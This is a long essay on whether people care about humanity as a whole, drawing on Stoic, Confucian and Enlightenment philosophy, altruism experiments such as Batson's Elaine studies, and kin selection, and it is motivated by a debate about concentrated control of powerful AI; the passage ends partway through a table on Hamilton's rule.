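# Do People Care About Humanity as a Whole? The Case For and Against Assuming It

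## What it means to assume that people care about humanity

Concern for humanity is the wish for other people in general to do well, including people one will never meet. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people have this wish by nature, and psychologists and economists have more recently tried to measure it. Outside those fields, people mostly assume this concern exists and use it as a premise, for example to argue that a ruler, an institution or a machine made by people would treat humanity well because humans care about one another and that care would carry over.

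In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd and a writer who goes by cousin_it debate an extreme case in which one person has sole command of an AI far more capable than any human. Herd expects a good outcome in most cases because he thinks most people are "basically good", which he defines as wishing others well more than ill. cousin_it expects a bad outcome because rulers with more power over their subjects have usually treated them worse, and points out that King Leopold II was good to Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Herd's definition concerns whether a person wishes others well on balance, while the Leopold example concerns how far that goodwill extends and what happens to it when a ruler can profit from mistreating people.

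### Four claims in one sentence

"People care about humanity" can mean at least four things, and they call for very different evidence.

The most modest version of the assumption is that people are able to care about any stranger. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson defends something close to this in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), an essay for the National Humanities Center. He writes that nobody can justify callousness by appeal to human nature, since "we are capable of more". That leaves open how many people do more. Egoists dispute even the claim about capacity. They hold that everything a person does aims in the end at that person's own benefit, and if this is true, nobody cares about strangers for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* lists Bentham, J. S. Mill and Nietzsche among the advocates of egoism, and Butler,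 Hume, Rousseau and Adam Smith among those who held that people are at least sometimes genuinely altruistic.

Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002), in *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, distinguish altruism from self-interest by its goal. A business executive who backs new bicycle paths in order to look good wants the paths only as a means, and will lose interest once an easier way of looking good comes along. An altruist wants the other person's welfare as an end. Batson and colleagues judge that the evidence now favours real altruism, though they cite Batson's own review for this. And an experiment in which people help one stranger whose story they have just heard does not show that they care about strangers in general.

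The next claim is that most people care about strangers to some degree. Testing it requires estimating how many people care, though "to some degree" sets a low bar. In a longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd remarks, without giving figures, that the average person gives little to strangers in charity but that a total of exactly zero is rare. If he is right, most people do care about strangers, but they may care very little.

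A stronger version holds that nearly everyone cares, rather than just most people. How much this difference matters depends on who makes the decision. If four in five people care about strangers, a large electorate will almost certainly contain a caring majority, but a single ruler chosen at random would have a one in five chance of lacking that concern. Rulers are not chosen at random, so the actual chance may differ. Herd himself guesses that people who are outright sadistic toward most others make up less than 1 per cent of humanity, perhaps much less, but that they hold more than their share of powerful positions.

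The last claim, about priority, is that concern for strangers prevails when it conflicts with self-interest or with the interest of one's own group. None of the other three claims implies it. Herd gives the example of the Russian nobility in the last decades of serfdom. The nobles could have eased the serfs' burdens at fairly little cost to themselves, but on the whole they did not. He takes this to show that they gave others' well-being a small but positive weight. (Herd says that he learned about the period by questioning AI models, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence.) His argument does not rely on the priority claim, because he reasons that a ruler with nearly unlimited wealth could be generous at almost no cost, so the conflict would hardly arise. That may be so, but then his argument depends much more on how little generosity would cost the ruler than on how strongly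 anyone cares about others.

If nearly everyone cares about humanity, then most people do, and if most people do, then people are able to. These inferences don't hold in reverse. Someone who uses a story of a heroic rescue to predict how the powerful will behave has moved from the capacity claim to the priority claim without evidence for either of the two claims between them.

### Concern for whom, or for what

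Caring about humanity can mean different things. It can mean caring about each person one meets or hears of, so that concern begins when one notices a particular person. It can also mean caring about all people counted together. Someone with this concern thinks two thousand deaths are worse than one thousand, even if every victim is an unidentified stranger. Finally, it can mean caring about the species as it continues over time, along with what it has built and learned. Someone who cares about that would mind human extinction over and above the deaths of the people alive at the time.

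A person can care about individual people without caring about humanity's future, and the reverse is also possible. A nurse may be tender with every patient and never think about the next century. Someone who wants civilisation to last for a million years may be willing to ruin many living people's lives for its sake, and people have often committed cruelties in the name of mankind.

Batson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that concern for the first object extends easily to the others. They argue that the altruism that comes from feeling for someone is directed at specific individuals, and that people may not be able to feel it for an abstract category such as the elderly or the homeless. People also feel it more readily for friends, kin and people like themselves, and it fades with time. In their example, a father organises a children's baseball team because his daughter wants to play.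 The team benefits the town, but he does it for his daughter and would probably lose interest if she switched to tennis. They quote the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1977 granted that pure altruism exists "on a small scale, over the short term, in certain circumstances" but thought it naive to count on it among thousands or millions.

Caring about a group as such is a separate motive, which Batson and colleagues call collectivism. It aims directly at the common good. Its weakness, in their account, is that it may extend only to a person's own group, or in-group.

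Writers on ethics often use the image of a moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare a person thinks deserves moral regard. In *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*, Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017) describe a series of rings with the self in the middle, then family, community, nation, all humans, other animals and beyond. They trace the idea to the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that benevolent affection extends first to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally influences how people treat animals. Edmund Burke had already argued in 1790 that attachment to one's own "little platoon" is the first step toward love of mankind. Peter Singer popularized the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), though he attributed the circle's growth to reason, whereas Lecky had attributed it to affection.

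Graham and colleagues add that the same person feels a pull in both directions. In the studies they review, three-year-olds gave more to siblings and friends than to strangers, but also reacted badly to unequal shares. A circle shows who counts but not how much, so a person may sincerely place every human being inside it and do next to nothing for most of them.

### Sharing, understanding, compassion and principle

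"Care" is as loose a word as "humanity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* separates several states that ordinary speech lumps together, and its example of a funeral for a friend's child shows how they mix. A guest may catch the sadness of the room without noticing its source, which is emotional contagion. The guest may also feel the parents' grief while knowing that it is the parents' own, which is empathy in the sense of sharing a feeling. Compassion, which psychologists also call empathic concern, is sorrow *for* the parents together with the wish that they suffer less. If the guest finds the occasion upsetting and would like to be elsewhere, that is personal distress.

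Empathy also commonly means understanding what another person feels. A swindler who can tell exactly what a widow fears has a lot of empathy in this sense.

The distinctions matter because a person can be in one of these states without being in the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a person can feel compassion after merely recognising that someone is in need, without sharing that person's emotion. Sharing a feeling does not guarantee compassion either, since some people find another's pain so overwhelming that they have no attention left for the sufferer. So evidence that people wince when they see others hurt does not show that they want to help. Writers also use the terms differently. Batson and colleagues use "empathy" for feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, which other writers call empathic concern.

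People may also help others out of principle. Someone may send money to flood victims on another continent without feeling anything in particular for them, because they believe every life matters equally. Kant thought that people should act from duty rather than inclination. Batson and colleagues call this motive principlism and define it by its ultimate goal, which is to uphold a moral principle such as justice. It can cover everyone, because a principle can apply to people one has never met. But they say it often seems weak, and people are good at finding reasons why the principle does not apply in a particular case. Someone who acts on principle alone wants justice done, and cares about other people's welfare only as part of that. Whether to call this caring about humanity is partly a question of definition, but predicting how someone will treat strangers depends on whether the motive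 reliably leads them to act.

### Putting a number on concern

Economists have a compact way of writing down how much one person cares about others. In the version that Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, use, with the subscripts left out, it is

U = u(own) + Σ α · u(other)

U stands for everything the person is trying to achieve. u(own) is the welfare the person gets from their own consumption, and u(other) is the welfare another individual gets from theirs. Welfare rises more slowly as consumption grows, so an extra dollar does more for the poor than for the rich. Σ means "add up over all the other people". The altruism weight, α, is how much the person values a given individual's welfare relative to their own. At 1 the two count equally, at 0 the person is indifferent to the other's welfare, and below 0 the person would rather the other fared badly. The formula is useful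 here because α can differ from one individual to the next.

Suppose three people put different weights on other people's welfare. A puts a weight of 0.8 on family and 0.4 on strangers, B puts 0.1 on everyone, and C puts 0.6 on family and −0.1 on strangers. Each faces two choices. In the first, they can give up 3 units of their own welfare so that a stranger gains 10. In the second, they can give 10 units to a stranger or 7 to a relative, without giving up any of their own welfare.

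| | Weight on family | Weight on strangers | Gives up 3 so that a stranger gains 10? | 10 to a stranger or 7 to a relative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes (4 against 3) | Relative (5.6 against 4) |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | No (1 against 3) | Stranger (1 against 0.7) |
| C | 0.6 | −0.1 | No (−1 against 3) | Relative (4.2 against −1) |

Impartial concern means giving everyone's welfare the same weight, whatever their relation to oneself. B is impartial among other people, though a strict utilitarian would want B to raise the weight to 1, so that others counted as much as B does. A favours family but still cares four times as much about strangers as B does, so a stranger in trouble should hope to meet A. How evenly people spread their concern is therefore separate from how much concern they have. Cappelen and colleagues asked people in sixty countries a question about dividing money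 between someone close and a stranger, and they acknowledge that it measures only how evenly concern is spread.

A and B both support the capacity claim, since each gives every stranger some positive weight. C does not refute it, because C's weight reflects only what C feels now, not what C could come to feel. If these three were the whole population, the majority claim would be true, although B adds only slight support. The claim about nearly everyone would be false because of C, but in a population of a million, a single C would make no difference.

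A, B and C differ on priority. A puts strangers ahead of self-interest in the first choice but behind family in the second. B puts strangers behind self-interest but ahead of family, and C puts them behind both. Some of these answers also depend on the stakes. A will help a stranger whenever the sacrifice is less than 40 per cent of the benefit, and B only when it is less than 10 per cent. The priority claim is therefore neither true nor false until it specifies how large the sacrifice is relative to the benefit.

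The formula also assumes answers to questions that are still open. It adds up the gains to different people, so B, who would not give up 3 units for one stranger, would do so for four strangers who each gained 10. Real people may not behave this way. The formula also has no term for humanity as a continuing whole, apart from the individuals who make it up. Finally, α does not identify motive, since compassion and principle can produce the same value, and someone who gives for the sake of reputation can appear to have a high α.

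There are three competing views about where these weights come from. The first is that concern for all people is part of human nature, the second is that natural concern favours kin and group, and the third is that people come to care about everyone through reasoning and institutions. Defenders of these views disagree about how much the weights vary between people and countries, whether favouring one's own people means indifference to the rest, whether feeling grows with the number of people in need, and whether concern lasts when it requires sacrifice or when people hold power. How much we can infer from the assumption that people care about humanity, including about how AI systems would treat humanity, depends on the answers.

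## The view that concern for all people is part of human nature

People who trace concern for humanity to human nature claim that we are born with an attachment to others that has no fixed limit on whom it can include, though it may start weak and need to be developed. They seldom claim that anyone cares about everyone equally. The Stoics, a Greek and Roman school that held that a good life is lived in agreement with nature, gave one detailed version of this view.

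### Hierocles and the circles

The Stoics started from an animal's attachment to itself. They held that a newborn animal is aware of its own body, is attached to it, and seeks whatever preserves it. They called this *oikeiōsis*, roughly "making something one's own", from the Greek word for a household. Parents feel the same attachment to their children. In *On Ends*, where a spokesman presents the Stoic position, Cicero derives the fellowship of all human beings from this parental love. The spokesman argues that it would be inconsistent for nature to make people have children and then not care for them, and that this bond extends to people who share nothing except being human.

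Hierocles, a Stoic of the early second century CE, pictured each person standing inside ten circles. In the surviving extracts, which Ramelli (2009) edited in *Hierocles the Stoic*, the person's own mind is at the centre and the nearest circle holds the body. Next come parents, siblings, wife and children, then uncles, aunts, grandparents, nephews, nieces and cousins, and then all other relatives. Beyond the family are the local district, the tribe, fellow citizens, people from neighbouring cities, people of the same ethnicity and finally the whole human race. Lecky described similar rings in 1869, some seventeen centuries later.

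Hierocles also tells readers to draw the circles in toward the centre by continually moving people from each circle into the one inside it. They should treat aunts and cousins as they would parents and siblings, and more distant relatives as they would aunts and cousins. He even advises calling cousins "brothers" and uncles "fathers", because such names show and strengthen affection. He accepts that distance in blood "will subtract something of goodwill", and asks people to make up part of the difference by effort.

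Hierocles distinguishes what people do by nature from what takes effort. He writes that "we are eager by nature to win over and make a friend of everyone". But he says this just after describing life as a long battle in which people need allies, so strangers are worth befriending partly because they are useful. He also thinks it complete madness to court strangers while neglecting one's own brothers. The outermost circle contains all humanity, but the extract comes from a treatise on how to treat relatives, and every example in it concerns relatives. He does not explain how to treat a foreigner as a fellow citizen.

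### Mencius and the child at the well

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, argued that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. In the translation given in *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2018), he rules out three selfish explanations: wanting to get on good terms with the parents, wanting a reputation among neighbours and friends, and disliking the sound of the child's cries. The suddenness matters because it leaves the onlooker no time to work out what there is to gain.

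Mencius claims only that anyone would feel something, not that anyone would run to the well. He treats the feeling as a sprout of benevolence that will grow if a person looks after it. The blog post *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6* sets out one reading, in which people become benevolent by gradually cultivating this first reaction until it is a settled part of their character. Mencius says that those who develop it fully can protect everyone "within the four seas", and that those who do not cannot even serve their own parents. He had rulers in mind. In Charles Muller's translation, *The Book of Mencius*, the ancient kings had a heart that could not stand to see others suffer, so their government could not stand to see the people suffer.

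One objection is that some people seem to have no such heart. Mencius answered with the example of Ox Mountain, which was once covered in trees. Woodcutters felled the trees and cattle ate the new shoots, until visitors assumed that nothing had ever grown there. He argued that people can lose their compassion in a similar way, through hardship and bad surroundings. This may well be true of many cruel people, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone who feels nothing at the well will count as damaged. It also makes the theory less useful for predicting how people will act, because a ruler born with a sprout of compassion may still be callous.

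Mencius did not conclude from the example of the child at the well that people should care about everyone equally. He attacked the followers of the philosopher Mozi for holding something like this view. When a Mohist named Yi Zhi said that love should have no gradations, though people practise it first with their parents, Mencius asked whether he really believed that people love a neighbour's baby as much as their own brother's child. He added that Heaven gives living things one root, whereas Yi Zhi's view gave them two. His point seems to be that benevolence grows out of love for one's family, and that equal love for everyone would need a second source, which he thought did not exist. Elsewhere he accused Mozi of in effect denying his own father, because loving a father no more than anyone else fails to treat him as a father.

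In the book's opening conversation, Mencius tells a king that no benevolent person has ever abandoned their kin (original text in *Liang Hui Wang I*, Chinese Text Project). Elsewhere he says that a good person is affectionate toward family, benevolent toward people in general, and sparing with animals and things. In terms of the altruism weight α from the formula above, Mencius thought that we should give every human being a positive α and relatives a higher one, and that the weight on strangers has to grow out of the weight on relatives.

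### Hutcheson and gravity

Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who later taught at Glasgow, went further than either of them, claiming that people wish everyone well even before any training. According to the Online Library of Liberty's *Hutcheson's Moral Philosophy*, Bernard Mandeville's *Fable of the Bees* helped provoke Hutcheson's *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). Mandeville thought that people behave virtuously because clever leaders flatter their pride. Hutcheson replied in the *Inquiry* that flattery could not work on people who cared only for themselves. We do not honour a traitor we have bribed, though he may be very useful to us, but we do honour people who try to serve the public and fail. If people admire public spirit even when it brings them nothing, they must already value something besides their own advantage.

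That argument shows at most that people admire benevolence. To support the claim that they also have it toward everyone, Hutcheson mostly asked readers to examine their own feelings. He wrote that if there were rational beings on the most distant planets, we would still wish them well. In his *Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions* (1728), he distinguished a calm, universal benevolence from passions such as pity and parental love. A passion needs a particular object to arouse it and then dies down. Calm benevolence is a settled desire for the happiness of everyone capable of happiness, and someone can have it while feeling very little. This distinction helps his case because no one could pity every human being at once, but a person might well have a standing wish that they all do well.

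Hutcheson thought this goodwill was stronger toward some people than others. He compared it to gravity, which may extend to every body in the universe but "increases as the Distance is diminish'd". There are too many people, living too far apart, he argued, for anyone to be of use to them all. Equal goodwill toward everyone would leave a person's benevolence "quite distracted" and useless, so nature gave people stronger feelings for their children, their friends and those who have helped them. Similarly, he thought, gravity that was equally strong at every distance would put an end to all regular motion.

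Hutcheson's comparison of goodwill to gravity clarifies his position but gives little evidence for it. A distant mountain attracts a book on a table, but the book does not slide toward it because friction is far stronger. If goodwill toward a stranger is that weak, it may never move anyone to act, even though Hutcheson is right that it is never zero. His good wishes for people on other planets require no sacrifice, so they cannot show how strong his goodwill is.

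Hutcheson knew that people do terrible things to one another, but he thought they seldom act out of malice and more often out of "some kind of limited Virtue". Robbers share their loot fairly, keep faith with each other and despise the honest people they rob. Persecutors think they are defending the truth. This is plausible as psychology, but it supports his theory less than he supposed. If loyalty to a party can so easily outweigh goodwill toward everyone, we can predict little from the existence of that goodwill about how people will behave when the two conflict. David Hume, who knew Hutcheson's work well, denied that love of mankind as such exists at all.

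### Watching Elaine

Both Mencius and Hutcheson needed to rule out the possibility that people who help others are really helping themselves. Batson's essay for the National Humanities Center quotes La Rochefoucauld's claim that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain. Batson countered this view with the empathy-altruism hypothesis. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) states the hypothesis that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person for whom one feels it.

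The third motive that Mencius excluded, the wish to stop hearing the cries, is a plausible alternative explanation of why people help. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and people can end the unpleasantness either by helping or by leaving. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues used this fact to distinguish the wish to relieve one's own distress from concern for the other person. People who help to relieve their own distress should leave whenever leaving is easier than helping, while people who want the other person to be better off should help even when they could walk away, because leaving does nothing for that person.

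Forty-four women students each watched, over what they took to be closed-circuit television, another student called Elaine receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. The researchers told half of the observers that they would see only the first two of up to ten rounds, so that escape was easy, and told the other half that they would have to watch all of them. They also varied how much empathic concern the observers were likely to feel, by showing them a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either close to the observer's own or very different. After the second round Elaine explained that she had once had a bad experience with an electric fence and found the shocks unusually hard to take. The assistant then asked the observer whether she would change places with Elaine. With eleven women in each group, the proportions who agreed were these:

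| | Easy escape (two rounds) | Difficult escape (all rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the observer | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the observer | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most observers helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, as the selfish explanation predicts. When she seemed similar, nearly all offered to take the shocks in her place, even when they could have left.

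Because similarity might affect helping in other ways, the researchers used a different method in a second experiment, with 48 women. They gave each woman a placebo and told her that it caused either warm, sensitive feelings or unease. A woman who attributed her unease to the pill would then see compassion as her real response to Elaine, while one who attributed her warmth to the pill would see distress as hers. When escape was easy, 83 per cent of the women who saw their response as compassion helped, compared with 33 per cent of those who saw it as distress. When escape was difficult, the figures were 58 and 75 per cent.

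The groups were small, but the pattern is hard to explain by a wish to escape an unpleasant sight. The test doesn't rule out other selfish motives, because someone who walks out on Elaine still feels guilty afterward. Over the next decade, Batson and others ran separate sets of experiments to test whether people help to avoid guilt, shame or social disapproval, to relieve their own sadness, or to share in the victim's relief. They reported that none of these motives explained the results.

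### Altruism or oneness

In 1997 Cialdini, Brown and colleagues accepted most of this but disputed the interpretation. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, they pointed out that ruling out selfish motives one at a time, in different situations, does not rule out selfishness, since a different motive may operate in each. They also proposed a new selfish motive, in which people who take another's point of view, or who feel close to them, come to see part of themselves in the other person, so that helping that person is partly helping oneself.

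In their first study, 90 students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member, and imagined that this person had just lost their apartment. They said how much help they would give and how much empathic concern they felt. To measure oneness, they chose one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and rated the extent to which they would use the word "we" to describe themselves and the other person. Empathic concern had a correlation of 0.45 with helping, and oneness had a correlation of 0.76. Once the analysis took oneness into account, empathic concern made no significant difference. Oneness uniquely explained 30 per cent of the variation in helping, and empathic concern less than half of one per cent. The pattern recurred in a second study, about the orphaned children of the person described, and in a third with 263 students, which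 added a much smaller favour, helping someone make a phone call.

Batson had already doubted that people ever merge with others in the required sense. Someone who feels compassion for a victim knows that the trouble is the victim's, and Batson suggested that compassion may even sharpen the distinction between self and other. In *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self–Other Merging?* (1997), Batson, Sager and colleagues tested the idea. Participants heard about a young woman in need and tried either to imagine her feelings or to remain objective. Some believed that she attended their own university, others a rival one. Imagining her feelings increased helping in both cases, and none of three measures of merging explained the increase. Cialdini's side replied that the help was superficial, and neither side conceded.

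Batson seems to have the stronger argument about motive. Cialdini and colleagues measured what students said they would do in imagined situations, and they inferred causes from correlations between the ratings. Helping someone is also not obviously selfish just because one feels close to them. The finding is consistent with Hierocles' view, since he called brothers parts of oneself and wanted people to use the names of close relatives for distant ones, a practice similar to saying "we" more often.

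Both sides agree that closeness matters a great deal, and this is more important for the question of whether people care about humanity than the points they dispute. The Arizona study measured students' willingness to help on a scale of increasingly demanding acts. For an evicted near stranger, whom they would recognise from class but not greet, the average answer fell between handing over an apartment guide and spending a few hours driving the person around to look for a place. For a family member, it fell between offering a bed until they found somewhere and letting them live rent-free for good. When the near stranger had died and left two children, the average was close to donating 25 dollars. For a relative's children, it was close to raising them as one's own. This looks a lot like Hutcheson's gravity, even though the stranger was a classmate. Batson's figures show a similar pattern.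 Of the eleven observers who saw Elaine as different from themselves and could easily leave, two helped.

### Very young children

If concern for others is natural, it should appear before adults have had much chance to teach it. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested whether 24 eighteen-month-olds would help an unfamiliar adult who had, for example, dropped a clothes peg out of reach or walked into a cupboard door with his arms full. In matching control cases, he threw the peg down on purpose or bumped into the cupboard without wanting to open it. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he had asked or looked at them, although he gave them no reward. They helped much less in the control cases. In a later study, the same researchers found that twenty-month-olds who had received a toy for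 helping went on to help less than those who had received nothing, which makes it unlikely that the children were helping for a prize.

This is good evidence that helping comes early and extends to strangers. But helping took very little effort, and the adult was in the same room. A toddler who picks up a peg may want the man to have it, or may simply like joining in and seeing a task completed. Older children do judge that harming strangers is wrong, but by that age the judgment may come from teaching and reasoning.

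Researchers have also looked for signs of moral preference in infants too young to help. Hutcheson had claimed that children listening to stories always side with the kind characters against the cruel ones. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, found a similar preference in infants under a year old. The infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many writers took this as a sign that people are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

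A much larger attempt to repeat the result failed. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analysed data from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. As first published in 2024, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reported that 49.3 per cent chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance. (The journal issued a correction in 2025.) In a comparison condition, in which the characters pushed an object with no goal of its own, 55.9 per cent chose the character that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

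The replication outweighs the original study of 28 infants, so the view that concern is natural should no longer rely on the hill experiment. Losing this evidence may matter less than it seems, because an infant could prefer a helper as a useful companion without caring about the climber. The replication also does not affect the evidence from toddlers, who did the helping themselves.

### From the child at the well to everyone

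In all the studies that still support this view, the helper either sees someone in need or has a vivid account of one particular person. Mencius's onlooker, too, sees the child about to fall into the well. A defender can reply that the onlooker would respond to *any* child, of whatever family or nation, and that this is already a kind of universal concern. This is partly right, but responding to any child one happens to see is different from caring about every child. Someone who would feel compassion for any child in danger in front of them may never think about children outside their own town.

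The difference matters most when people make decisions about others from a distance. An official who cuts a food programme in a remote province does not see the people affected, as a bystander would see a child about to fall into a well. To conclude that the official will care about them, one has to assume that something brings them to mind as people in need, that the official responds even if they seem very different, and that the response is strong enough to compete with whatever the official stands to gain. If thousands are affected, the response must also depend to some degree on how many there are. The escape experiments and the studies of toddlers do not establish any of these assumptions. Hutcheson's calm benevolence would at least provide a constant wish for everyone's good, but he had less evidence for it than for any other part of his theory.

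Mencius knew that people can feel compassion without extending it to everyone. He told King Xuan of Qi how the king had once seen an ox on its way to slaughter, could not bear its frightened look, and ordered his men to use a sheep instead. The king's subjects thought he was being mean with his money. Mencius said that he had acted from compassion, and had chosen the sheep because he had seen the ox but not the sheep. He then asked why a king whose kindness reached an ox did nothing for his own people, and said that the king was able to help them but was not doing it.

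## The view that natural concern is partial

King Xuan spared the ox because he had seen it, and David Hume thought most human kindness works this way. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that other people's suffering moves us when we see it or picture it vividly, and that we have no general love of mankind that would move us otherwise.

### Hume on the love of mankind

Hume came to this view while trying to explain honesty. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of the *Treatise*, he asks why someone who has borrowed money should pay it back. He thinks we praise actions for the motives behind them, so there must be some motive for repaying the loan besides the wish to be honest, or the explanation is circular. Self-interest cannot be this motive, because it causes injustice when nothing restrains it. Kindness to the lender fails if the lender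 is an enemy, or a miser who will never use the money, or if the borrower's own family needs it badly. Concern for the public fails because the borrower must repay even a secret loan in which the public has no stake. People who pay their debts are also seldom thinking about the public. Hume calls concern for the public "too remote and too sublime" to move most people against their own interest.

Hume then argues more generally that people have no natural "love of mankind, merely as such". He thinks we love people for their qualities, for what they have done for us, or for some connection they have with us. His argument relies on a comparison with sexual love, which everyone has by nature and which strengthens other feelings, so that wit or kindness produces more affection. If we also naturally loved everyone, that love should have a similar effect, and a good quality in someone should attract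 us more than an equally bad one repels us. Hume sees no sign of this. The test is reasonable, but it could only detect a fairly strong affection. Hutcheson, who compares this love to gravity, could reply that a very weak pull toward everyone would be hard to notice among ordinary likes and dislikes.

Hume thought people can care about strangers. He describes a man who is generous "even to the greatest strangers", and he says that the happiness or misery of any creature that can feel affects us somewhat when it is near us and we see it vividly. He attributes this to sympathy, by which he means catching another's feeling. This is closer to empathy, in the sense of sharing a feeling, than to compassion. He argues that because we also catch feelings from animals, sympathy does not prove that we have a special affection for humanity.

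In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume says that we never observe another person's feeling directly. We infer it from its effects, such as a cry, or its causes, such as a surgeon laying out bandages and heating the irons. Our idea of the feeling then becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling itself, much as one vibrating string sets off others with the same tension. So anything that makes the idea livelier strengthens the sympathy. The philosopher G. J. Mattey, summarising an earlier part of the *Treatise*, lists several such influences: shared manners, character, country and language, then physical nearness, kinship and acquaintance. If Hume is right, the altruism weight α that someone puts on a stranger varies with how vividly that stranger comes to mind.

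Hume adds that an Englishman in Italy is a friend, as a European is in China, and that perhaps we would love a man simply as a man if we met him on the moon. He takes these cases to show that we care about people for their relation to ourselves, which matters more when few others share it. But the moon example also implies that being human can be such a relation, at least where humans are scarce.

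Hume concludes that, since none of these motives makes people honest by nature, they must have learned justice from education and conventions. People set up rules of property mainly out of self-interest, because everyone gains when everyone keeps them. A single just act may still do harm, as when a judge takes from a poor man to give to a rich one. Sympathy later makes us approve of rules that benefit society. In the next part of the *Treatise*, titled *Justice and Property* in a modern reprint, Hume adds that if people had a strong and extensive benevolence, they would never have dreamt of such rules. Strangers mostly deal fairly with one another, but on this account that is weak evidence that they care about one another, since the rules would produce the same behaviour.

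Hume saw a difficulty in basing morality on sympathy, which is partial. We sympathise more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we approve of the same virtues in China as in England. He answers that we correct for distance, as we do with sight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but we do not say it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a diligent servant may inspire more affection than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but we do not therefore say that the servant has the better character. People could hardly talk to one another about character if each judged only from their own position, so they settle on "steady and general points of view" and ask how a person affects those who deal with him.

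This correction changes our judgments much more than our motivation. In *Of goodness and benevolence*, Hume writes that generosity seldom extends beyond friends and family, or at most beyond one's country, and that the heart "does not always take part" in our impartial opinions. He thinks these opinions are good enough for conversation, the pulpit, the theatre and the schools. So someone may sincerely condemn cruelty in a distant country but give up nothing to stop it, and a survey of moral opinions would not reveal that lack of motivation.

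### Smith's earthquake

Hume's friend Adam Smith described the same weakness of feeling but thought that something else makes up for it when people act. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Smith imagines that an earthquake swallows up the whole empire of China. *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake* points out that the Lisbon earthquake had happened less than a decade earlier. Smith says that a humane European with no connection to China would first express great sorrow at the news, reflect on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculate about the effects on European trade. Then he would go back to his business or his pleasures as calmly as if nothing had happened. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he would snore soundly "over the ruin of a hundred millions of his brethren", provided he had never seen them.

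People who quote the passage often stop there, but Smith goes on to ask whether the same man would let those hundred million die to save his finger. He answers that human nature "startles with horror" at the thought, and that the world has never produced a villain capable of it. He then asks why people whose feelings are so selfish so often act generously. He credits "reason, principle, conscience", which he pictures as an impartial spectator inside us, because he thinks benevolence is only a "feeble spark" and too weak to be the explanation. When we are about to affect other people's happiness, conscience makes us see that each of us is only one of the multitude and no better than anyone else in it. Smith compares this to looking at the landscape outside his window, which appears smaller than his room. He knows its real size only because he can imagine standing somewhere else, and he thinks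 we learn how little we matter in the same way.

So for Smith the man's sleep and his refusal have different causes, and we can't infer much about one from the other. Someone who cites the sleep to show that people would trade strangers' lives for trifles leaves out half of Smith's argument. It would also be a mistake to cite the refusal as evidence of love for humanity, since Smith says the motive is usually not love of our neighbour or of mankind, but love of "what is honourable and noble" and of the dignity of our own characters. Such a person may protect strangers quite reliably, but partly because he could not bear to be someone who harmed them.

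It is less clear how reliably conscience restrains self-interest. Smith offers no evidence that nobody would sacrifice millions of distant lives to save a finger, and Leopold II, who never visited the Congo, let a great many people die there for a much larger gain. The example also concerns causing deaths to avoid a loss, which most people find far worse than failing to prevent them. Smith does say conscience can make people give up their own great interests for the greater interests of others. But he thinks good wishes are enough for people we can neither help nor hurt, and he calls constant grief for distant misery absurd and useless: "To what purpose should we trouble ourselves about the world in the moon?" That was a fair excuse for eighteenth-century Europeans, who heard news from China months late, but it is weaker for people who can send money there in a minute.

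### Kin, partners and reputation

Other things being equal, Hume observed, people naturally love their own children most, then their nephews, then their cousins, and strangers least. Two centuries later, biologists had an explanation for this order. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so a gene that makes its bearer help others at a cost seems bound to disappear. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that it can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. The condition, Hamilton's rule, is

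rb > c

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance beyond that of any two members of the population that they share a given gene by common descent. Both b and c measure reproduction, not happiness. Suppose that helping costs 3 units and brings the recipient 10:

| Recipient | r | r × 10 | More than 3? | Benefit needed to justify a cost of 3 |
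|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child or full sibling | 1/2 | 5 | Yes | More than 6 |
| Nephew or niece | 1/4 | 2.5 | No | More than 12 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 1.25 | No | More than 24 |
| Stranger | 0 | 0 | No | No benefit is large enough |

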